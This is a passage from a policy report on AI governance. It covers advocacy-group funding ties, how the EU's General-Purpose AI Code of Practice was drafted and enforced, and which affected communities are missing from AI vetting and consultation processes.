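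Anthropic helps fund the super PACs that Carson helps run. These are separate from his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the funding does not show that Anthropic pays for the group's policy work. The group has also taken positions that do not suit Anthropic. It opposed federal preemption, while Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws, and it asked for the release of a framework that Anthropic had already seen. Officials should still treat the group's endorsement of an Anthropic proposal as weaker evidence of outside support than an endorsement from a group without this connection.

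Companies can also use questions about funding to pressure advocacy groups. In 2025, while in court with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for documents about any support from Musk and its communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know why Encode had backed Musk's side in the case. Encode denied that Musk had funded it, and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics while the bill was before the legislature. Advocacy groups could answer most fair questions about their independence by naming their large donors, without giving a company their private discussions of a law it opposes.

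## How Europe drafted its code of practice

Nearly 1,000 people helped draft Europe's rules for frontier models, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, between September 2024 and July 2025. The drafting was the largest open process so far for writing such rules. Europe already had the Code while an American nonprofit was suing to see a seven-page framework for the same kind of model.

The EU AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models and reduce the risks, but it doesn't specify which risks to look for or who should do the testing. The Code supplies these details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk.

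### Who could take part

The European AI Office took applications in August 2024. Under its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), AI companies could join if they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups and organisations of authors and other rightsholders had to be present in the EU and show that they represented people the Code would affect. Academics and other experts could apply from anywhere, but only as individuals. The Commission did not pay any participants, which made taking part harder for a small charity than for a company with a policy department.

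Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, held online on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists model providers (the companies that develop the models), businesses that build on their models, industry associations, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts among the participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports nearly 400 approved organisations. Attendance could be higher than that because an organisation could send several people and academics signed up separately.

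Thirteen independent experts, serving unpaid as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the code of practice. They had applied for the job, and the AI Office chose them for their expertise, independence and ability to run such a process. They had to declare their interests and could have no financial stake that might affect their judgement. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

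### Three drafts and a closed final stage

The chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. They discussed each version online and then sent written comments, which the chairs used to write the next draft.

| Text | Published | Deadline for comments | Written comments |
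|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Not stated |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 comments on the first draft. The chairs had three weeks to read them and write the second draft, which meant reading about 17 comments a day on top of the drafting. In the second draft, also published by the Commission, they acknowledged that the short interval had led them to concentrate on clarifying and adding detail.

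Participants never got to comment on a fourth draft. The final text came more than three months after the last deadline for comments and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. If so, those companies could influence the text when the other participants could no longer see it.

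### The providers' workshops

Because the Code was mainly for model providers, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops where they could talk directly with the chairs in each round of drafting. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), nobody could reveal who had said what, but all participants in the wider process would get high-level minutes. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes.

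Other participants had far less chance to speak. The Commission invited some of them to speak in working-group meetings, and the rest could answer polls. They submitted questions in advance through a website, where others voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. People without a speaking slot could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the deadline to request a slot sometimes passed before participants received the document under discussion. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

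In a private meeting with the Commission, Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited to the provider workshops, which implies a little over 30 providers among nearly 400 participating organisations. But an hour with the people drafting the text gives a participant more influence than one vote among hundreds on which question the drafters should answer.

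One reasonable defence of the workshops is that the chairs needed to know whether companies could carry out the measures in the draft, and companies would not discuss unreleased models in front of their competitors' customers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Neither argument explains the missing minutes, which could have described the companies' requests without revealing trade secrets.

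The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Two of the three firms had business ties to large AI companies, and several of those companies were paying members of the third, a think tank. Insiders said the consultants summarised written comments for the drafters, and a biased summary could do harm unnoticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. The Commission had not replied to the campaigners' request for comment by the time they published.

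### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The main dispute in the safety chapter was over which risks every provider must assess. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft added a category of risks that providers only had to consider.

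Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to move to the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory saw both companies' confidential lobbying papers and found the request in identical words, which suggests that the companies coordinated or used the same source. The chairs made the change in the third draft.

Rights groups objected immediately. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It also complained that the draft had made it optional to consider privacy risks. Members of the European Parliament told the Commission that the drafters were reinterpreting a law that elected legislators had agreed on, and called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor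 of Big Tech* (2025).

The lobbying papers show that the companies asked for this change, but the chairs also had a legal reason to make it. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose an employer uses Heron to rank job applicants and the model marks down people with foreign names. A much weaker model could do the same, so on a strict reading the danger does not come from Heron's advanced capabilities. CDT considered that reading too narrow. Both readings had support in the Act, so the chairs might have made the change without any lobbying.

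The final text requires providers to always assess four risks: hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. Rights groups therefore recovered part of what they had lost. But Larkfield would be the first to judge whether Heron's bias was serious enough to count as a systemic risk, and an official who disagreed would have to challenge that judgement.

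Automated AI research is also no longer listed separately, though providers may still have to consider it as a source of other risks. This change drew much less public debate, and it is unclear who wanted it. It now looks at least as important as the change on discrimination, because METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing AI research.

### What happened to external testing

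Under the first draft, providers would have had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or outside evaluators. The draft left most of the details open. The chairs asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary, and how the Code should account for the small number of evaluators available.

The final chapter is more specific, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Independent evaluators with relevant expertise must assess a model, and the company must give them adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip the external evaluation if the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable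 efforts.

The changes gave evaluators better access but also gave companies two ways to avoid using them. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had opposed external evaluation, though much less strongly than the copyright rules. Companies may have won the two exceptions, but the chairs themselves had raised both underlying problems in the first draft. The requirement for external evaluation survived, which is evidence that companies did not get everything they asked for.

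How easily companies can use the second exception depends on who counts as qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from a provider's financial, managerial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict scoring would make evaluations more trustworthy, but if only three firms in Europe passed and all were busy, Larkfield could more easily claim that it had found nobody. The office could prevent this by keeping a public list of qualified evaluators and their availability.

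The AI Office is also considering much deeper access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with roughly an employee's access. They could then examine the company's unreleased models.

### Complaints that the Code went too far

Many companies thought the Code was too demanding. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft said it went beyond the Act. Euronews (2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Even after the final text appeared, the trade group CCIA Europe called the Code's burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

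Some of this pressure seems to have worked, most clearly on copyright. The second draft required companies to check whether data they obtained from others infringed copyright, but the third only required them to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The European Writers' Council complained to the Commission about a rushed procedure.

The Code is voluntary, so companies could use the threat of not signing to win such changes. A code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, and a civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". But companies that refused would still have to obey the Act, and the Commission could have written common rules itself if the Code had failed.

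In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not answer the complaints one by one. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also describes the Code as valuable. It reports that some civil society groups complained of privileged access for American companies, while others praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and technical demands were barriers.

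### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had accepted all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed.

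Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Apple is not on the list of signatories either, though both companies were on the reported list for the provider workshops. No major Chinese developer has signed.

Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI Office also discusses with them how to apply the Code, in a continuing forum called the Signatory Taskforce.

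### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. In 2025, industry had pressed for a delay, and the EU later postponed other parts of the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

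That delay makes the earlier change on discrimination more important. One argument for leaving bias out of the Code's mandatory list is that businesses using a model are better placed to check for it. But a business that builds a hiring tool on Heron will not face the Act's high-risk rules until the end of 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on ordinary discrimination law, and may not know a model was involved.

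The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them on 26 August. One set covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law, and there has been no public sign of a fine.

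Before enforcement began, researchers and advocacy groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In 2025, the chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, which had 38 a year later. The Commission has asked for 38 more across the whole office, if the 2027 budget allows. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended.

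### What a thousand participants could and could not do

Because the drafts were public, critics could see when discrimination moved to the optional list. They objected within weeks, while the text could still change, and the final version restored some attention to fundamental rights. American groups cannot track and challenge changes to the White House framework in this way because it is unpublished. The large number of participants also gave the chairs expertise that no single ministry has, from copyright law to biosecurity.

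Participants could not vote on the text. The chairs were supposed to reflect submissions "as far as possible", but unlike an American agency under notice and comment, they did not have to explain why they rejected one. Even if three hundred organisations asked for the same clause, the chairs could still leave it out because one company might refuse to sign.

Some participants concluded that their presence only made the process look fairer than it was, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared a weaker Code without them, and the partial return of fundamental rights to the text suggests staying was worthwhile. They would have had more influence if the Commission had published the workshop minutes, given reasons for major changes and allowed two weeks of comments on a fourth draft. These steps would have added little time to a process that finished more than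 two months late.

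## Which affected communities are missing

Affected communities are the people who bear the consequences of a model's release, restriction or misuse but neither build nor regulate it. Nearly 1,000 people helped draft Europe's code of practice, but an ordinary patient, warehouse worker or fraud victim could have joined only through an organisation. Their position is even weaker in most other processes that produce vetting rules.

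### Four kinds of representation

A community has representation in the drafting of a rule if one of its members, or somebody answerable to it, can put its interests to the drafters while the text can still change. By this definition, a company that promises its model will help patients does not represent patients, because they cannot replace it or overrule it. Communities can get representation in four main ways:

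- A seat puts a member of the group on the body that writes the rule or advises on it. Britain's Government Digital Service has an advisory panel on responsible AI whose remit includes the views of frontline public workers, as its chair explains in Tennison (2026), *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. The panel advises on the government's own use of AI and has no role in vetting models.
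- An organisation can speak for a group, as the AFL-CIO does for union members. Officials then deal with an experienced negotiator, but about nine in ten American employees do not belong to a union.
- A right to comment lets anyone write to the drafters. Under notice and comment, an American agency has to consider what people send, but it does not have to agree.
- In a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, organisers choose people at random, brief them and ask them to discuss a question together. The members answer to no particular group, but together they should resemble the population.

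Any of these can be nearly worthless if the drafters ignore the result. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) rates AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The scale's five levels are informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and giving them the final decision. All three governments informed and consulted the public, but none involved it, which would have meant working with people throughout the process.

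### Who has a stake

The table lists the groups with the most to gain or lose. The third column uses the definition of catastrophic risk in recent American bills: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

| Group | Stake | Does catastrophic risk cover it? | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Lost jobs, surveillance, automated firing | No | Unions; public comments |
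| People exposed to fraud | Convincing scams and deepfakes in large numbers | Rarely, because each fraud is a separate incident | Consumer groups |
| People exposed to discrimination | Biased decisions on jobs, housing and credit | No; the European code leaves the first judgement to the provider | Civil rights groups |
| Patients and customers of small hospitals, banks and utilities | Attacks on services they cannot easily replace | Partly; one large attack counts, many small ones may not | Trade associations; no known channel for choosing trusted partners |
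| Users of a withdrawn model | Sudden loss of a tool they rely on | No; the government's order causes the harm | Lawsuits; no right to a hearing under the FRONTIER Act |
| Smaller developers | Compliance costs, late launches, loss of a model they build on | No | Trade groups; few had a place at the August briefing |
| People in countries with no frontier developer | Attacks from abroad, loss of access | Partly; disasters can cross borders, but lost access does not count | United Nations bodies without power to make rules |

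The definition can miss a very large harm, such as widespread fraud. Suppose criminals use Heron to steal $2,000 from each of 600,000 people. The total loss of $1.2 billion is above the threshold, but it is spread across thousands of separate crimes, so Heron could pass its review even if everyone involved expected the fraud.

The clause is less clear about small hospitals. An attack that killed five patients at one hospital would fall well below 50 deaths. If criminals used the same flaw to kill five people at each of 40 hospitals, the total would be 200, but lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or 40. A hospital administrator involved in the drafting would probably have asked for the clause to settle this.

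A narrow definition would be reasonable if other laws covered all the harms it leaves out. American discrimination and consumer protection laws do cover some of them. But OpenAI's blueprint leaves fraud, discrimination and other near-term harms to whatever rules survive federal preemption, and Khan points out that the blueprint does not identify those rules.

### Who takes part in AI consultations

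The White House has not published a list of the people who helped write its vetting framework. The best figures cover who responds to governments' open consultations on AI in general.

The largest consultation was the one in 2025 on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a statement of its AI priorities. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to sort all 10,068 submissions. Individuals sent 93 per cent of them. About 95 per cent of these individual submissions concerned copyright, often its effects on artists, and more than 90 per cent were very short and made no substantive proposal. IFP therefore looked for policy ideas mainly in 721 submissions from organisations. Among these organisations, frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure and deregulation and to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks.

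Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 American consultations on AI across ten agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80 per cent of which came from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one such pair, an animator and the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry both described AI companies as a threat to their livelihoods. Of the remaining 2,664 comments, 709 (27 per cent) came from business, the largest group.

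The exclusions made sense for a study of evidence, because short letters rarely cite any. But earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, and a survey of 115 former environmental regulators found that they valued data and technical recommendations. A union member who signs a standard letter therefore increases the number of comments but probably doesn't change the rule.

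The table adds smaller consultations and one expert body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) provides the Californian figures, which are counts of responses to its draft. The United Nations is the source for the membership of its new scientific panel on AI.

| Process | Date | Number | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | June to August 2023 | 510 submissions, 447 of them public | Of the public ones: individuals 36%, firms 24%, nonprofits 14% |
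| Colombia, AI roadmap | January to February 2024 | 73 responses | Academia 58%, private sector 25%, civil society 4% |
| United States, open model weights | February to March 2024 | 326 comments | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, nonprofits 5% |
| California, expert report on frontier AI | From March 2025 | Over 60 submissions | Academia, industry and civil society at least 25% each |
| UN scientific panel on AI | February 2026 | 40 members | 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions |

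The Californian consultation was closest to the subject of vetting and had the most even balance between sectors, but at most a quarter of its submissions came from outside the three main sectors. None of these counts shows how many respondents were nurses, bank customers or people who had lost money to a scam. Colombia came closest to collecting this kind of detail, because it asked respondents about their ethnicity, sex and disability. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that it had heard mainly from experts and institutions.

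Turnout is only part of the problem, because drafters may pay attention to some groups and not others. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the Action Plan letters with those in the finished plan. Individuals worried mostly about AI's effects on their lives, while the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This does not prove companies changed the plan, since an administration that already favoured deregulation might have written much the same text without any letters.

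Tran and colleagues also found that, at equal length, comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and university comments cited 2.4 times as many. Individuals cited 38 per cent fewer than businesses. The number of citations is a poor measure of their quality, and companies may rely on private data that they cannot cite. But a regulator could not fairly give a lack of evidence as the reason for ignoring nonprofits.

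### Countries without a frontier developer

International bodies have a similar gap. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, and 118 had joined none, according to a 2024 UN report cited in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Most of the 118 are in the Global South. The UN has created its own AI bodies since that report.

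Those bodies are much more inclusive. The scientific panel received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries and can have at most two members of any nationality. All member states can join a separate Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. But neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. A government in Kenya or Peru can use the panel's findings to question an American official, but it cannot make the NSA test for a danger that mainly affects Kenyans or Peruvians.

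*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a separate track at the international AI summits for states that lead in AI. The possible members are the European Union and 15 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The paper favors including the Global South in the summits in other ways. A small group could probably agree on technical standards sooner, but it would also be the most likely to overlook what happens when a country loses access to a model. In June, the American export-control order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models everywhere, and their governments had no part in the decision.

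### Why the gap persists

The subject of a rule largely determines whom officials invite to help write it. Officials writing a test for hacking skills will call security experts, and a tenants' group has little reason to attend a meeting that excludes housing discrimination from the start. People may also not know they have a stake, and they cannot complain about a model if they don't know anyone used it. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes a recent report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which found that people often do not know when AI has contributed to a decision about them.

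More people are excluded because the benchmark is classified and officials choose who sees the framework. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, although nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. She called this an industrial policy without accountability.

Even open consultations can be hard for small groups to answer. The 2024 American consultation on open model weights asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and allowed 36 days for responses. If a charity's only policy officer spent two hours on each sub-question, the response would take 104 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. A company with a legal department could divide the questions among ten people and finish in two days.

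Colombia gave people even less time to comment, from 29 January to 6 February 2024, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the deadline and said that citizens had improved it. Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content largely intact, with no changes marked as responses to comments.

Even those who find the time may not know how to write a comment that officials can use. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of American rulemaking in general, found that 63 per cent of industry comments concentrated on economic effects and 39 per cent of union comments on safety, while individuals raised concerns about many different subjects. Officials can answer one well-organised economic objection more easily than many separate concerns.

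AI could help people write public comments. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, had people draft comments with and without a language model, and found that the model made the task significantly easier. But they warn that it could also widen the gap, since experienced lobbyists can use the same tools. AI also would not help anyone comment on a document that the government keeps secret.

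### Expertise or representation

The best case for leaving vetting to experts begins with the fact that an engineered pathogen could kill people of any income, occupation or nationality, so everyone has much the same interest in preventing it. The important question is whether the test works, which a randomly chosen citizen cannot judge. Wider consultation also takes time, and a more capable model may appear every couple of months. And the public may want to discuss something else, as the thousands of copyright letters about the Action Plan suggest.

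A citizens' assembly should not decide how many attempts a hacking test needs, and it could not meet during every 30-day review. But the claim that everyone faces the same risk fits pathogens much better than cyberattacks, the subject of the only federal review now in operation. A large bank can repair a flaw in days, while a rural hospital with one technician may need months, so once attackers get the model, the hospital's patients will be in danger for much longer than the bank's customers.

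Early access shows the difference between technical questions and value judgements. Suppose officials can give only 50 hospitals early access to Heron, and that this halves each one's chance of suffering a successful attack. The 50 largest hospitals treat 5 million people, and each faces a 10 per cent chance of such an attack. The 50 weakest treat 1 million people, and each faces a 40 per cent chance. Choosing the largest would spare an average of 250,000 patients from disruption (5 million × 5 per cent), while choosing the weakest would spare 200,000 (1 million × 20 per cent).

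Experts can improve every number in this example, but they cannot say whether the extra 50,000 patients matter more than the smaller hospitals' patients, who may have nowhere else to go. Officials make this kind of choice whenever they approve a list of partners, and they currently do so without hearing from either group of patients.

The same is true of delay. If a later launch prevents an attack on power companies, their customers benefit, but a small business that had planned to use Heron loses a month's income. A calculation of total costs and benefits can show that the delay is worth it overall, but not whether the business should bear the loss alone. Test results also can't settle whether 50 deaths in one incident should count while 500 separate frauds do not, so someone has to decide.

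Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown who also works for IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that public involvement would build trust in AI policy. He notes that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent but disagree about what to prioritise. This disagreement is a reason to consult the public, though it also means no process will satisfy everyone.

The objection about time is stronger for individual reviews than for the rules behind them. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers. A three-month citizens' panel would fit within that period if the organisers started promptly. The criteria for trusted partners could go through the same process once and then apply to dozens of models.

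### Citizens' assemblies and their effect on rules

Taiwan is the clearest case of an assembly followed by a law. On 23 March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs gathered 447 citizens online to discuss how to deal with deepfakes and false information. They met in small groups on a platform built at Stanford and compared several policy options, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the resulting package and the rest could live with it.

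According to Tang, the government proposed a draft fraud law in May and the legislature passed it in July. Wang reported for the news site Focus Taiwan that platforms must stop hosting advertisements that they know are fraudulent or that people have reported, or face fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million. Tang credits the measures with cutting impersonation scam advertisements by more than 94 per cent within a year.

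Tang ran Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and so has a stake in this account. At the time, the ministry promised only that the citizens' views would provide "important references" for policy. The law was also part of a larger campaign. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, credits a government-wide programme, which included AI tools for detecting suspicious accounts, with halving losses from online scams in its first year. The assembly may have shaped the law and made it easier to pass, but nobody can say how much of the fall in fraud it caused.

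For vetting, the speed matters more than the exact size of the effect. The assembly met for a day, and a bill followed about two months later. The participants were also the people scammers target, so they had relevant experience. They would have had much less to contribute to designing a cyber range.

Other assemblies have had no comparable effect. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly chosen citizens met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control, as the organisers report in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A university ran the assembly, and no government had promised to act on the results. In November 2026, about 150 people from all 27 EU countries finished a three-month panel with 23 recommendations on democracy, some of them about AI. The Commission said these would inform its work, according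 to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but that does not commit it to adopting any of them.

An American proposal would give an assembly much more power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected citizens with two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. CAISI would probably help prepare the training materials and would check the candidate constitutions for risks. It would therefore have a good deal of influence over the council, and the White House would have influence over CAISI.

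Random selection can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, the chance that a random assembly of *n* people includes none of its members is:

P(none) = 0.98ⁿ

A randomly selected 40-person assembly has about a 45 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. The chance falls to 13 per cent for 100 people and to almost zero for the 447 in Taiwan's assembly. Organisers can set quotas for age or region, but they will rarely set one for people who depend on a dialysis clinic with old software, so those patients need a seat or an organisation of their own.

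### Reserved seats and paid participation

Reserved seats can carry real power, as they do at the International Labour Organization. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the organization's annual conference, and each delegate votes independently. A new convention needs a two-thirds majority, so workers' delegates can help pass or defeat it. However, a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The system also favours workers who have unions, because governments choose the workers' delegate in agreement with the main labour organisations.

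The FRONTIER Act's expert panels, which would advise the Commerce Department on licensing verifiers, are an obvious place for such seats. The department could include someone from a rural hospital or a small utility on the cyber panel. That person would need to know how long it takes to repair a hospital's systems and what happens to patients in the meantime, but not how Heron works.

Inviting affected communities to take part does little if they cannot afford to attend. California has long dealt with this problem in its regulation of electricity, gas and telephone companies. A consumer group that takes part in a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission and contributes substantially to the decision can recover its reasonable costs from the utility, which normally passes them on to its customers. To qualify, the group must show that the commission adopted at least part of its argument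 or recommendation, so the payments also create a record of which groups influenced which decisions.

But a group has to spend the money first and may never get it back. An AI law could require a fixed sum to be paid in advance to groups that show whom they represent. Twenty grants of $100,000 a year would cost $2 million annually, or $400,000 for each of the five largest developers if they split it equally. The developers should have no say in who receives the money.

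### AI agents as representatives

Secrecy is the hardest barrier to remove, because getting a grant or a seat doesn't give anyone a security clearance. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a possible way around it. An AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In principle, the agents could discuss material that a government or company will not show the people interviewed.

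In the main experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. They tried taking part in the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. They preferred agents to the single system. Agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The other participants in each discussion were simulated people, so the experiment did not test how the agents would handle a dispute between real communities.

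The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people only, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the group's final budget came to the one a person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 25 per cent each, the differences would add up to 40 and the similarity would be 80. People got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence. A community that knew how to instruct its agents, or could pay for a better model, would therefore have an advantage.

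Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose models are subject to government testing. They recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, which is especially important when the material is secret. If an agent had read the NSA's threshold and accepted it on behalf of a hospital's patients, the patients would have no way to check whether that decision was good for them.
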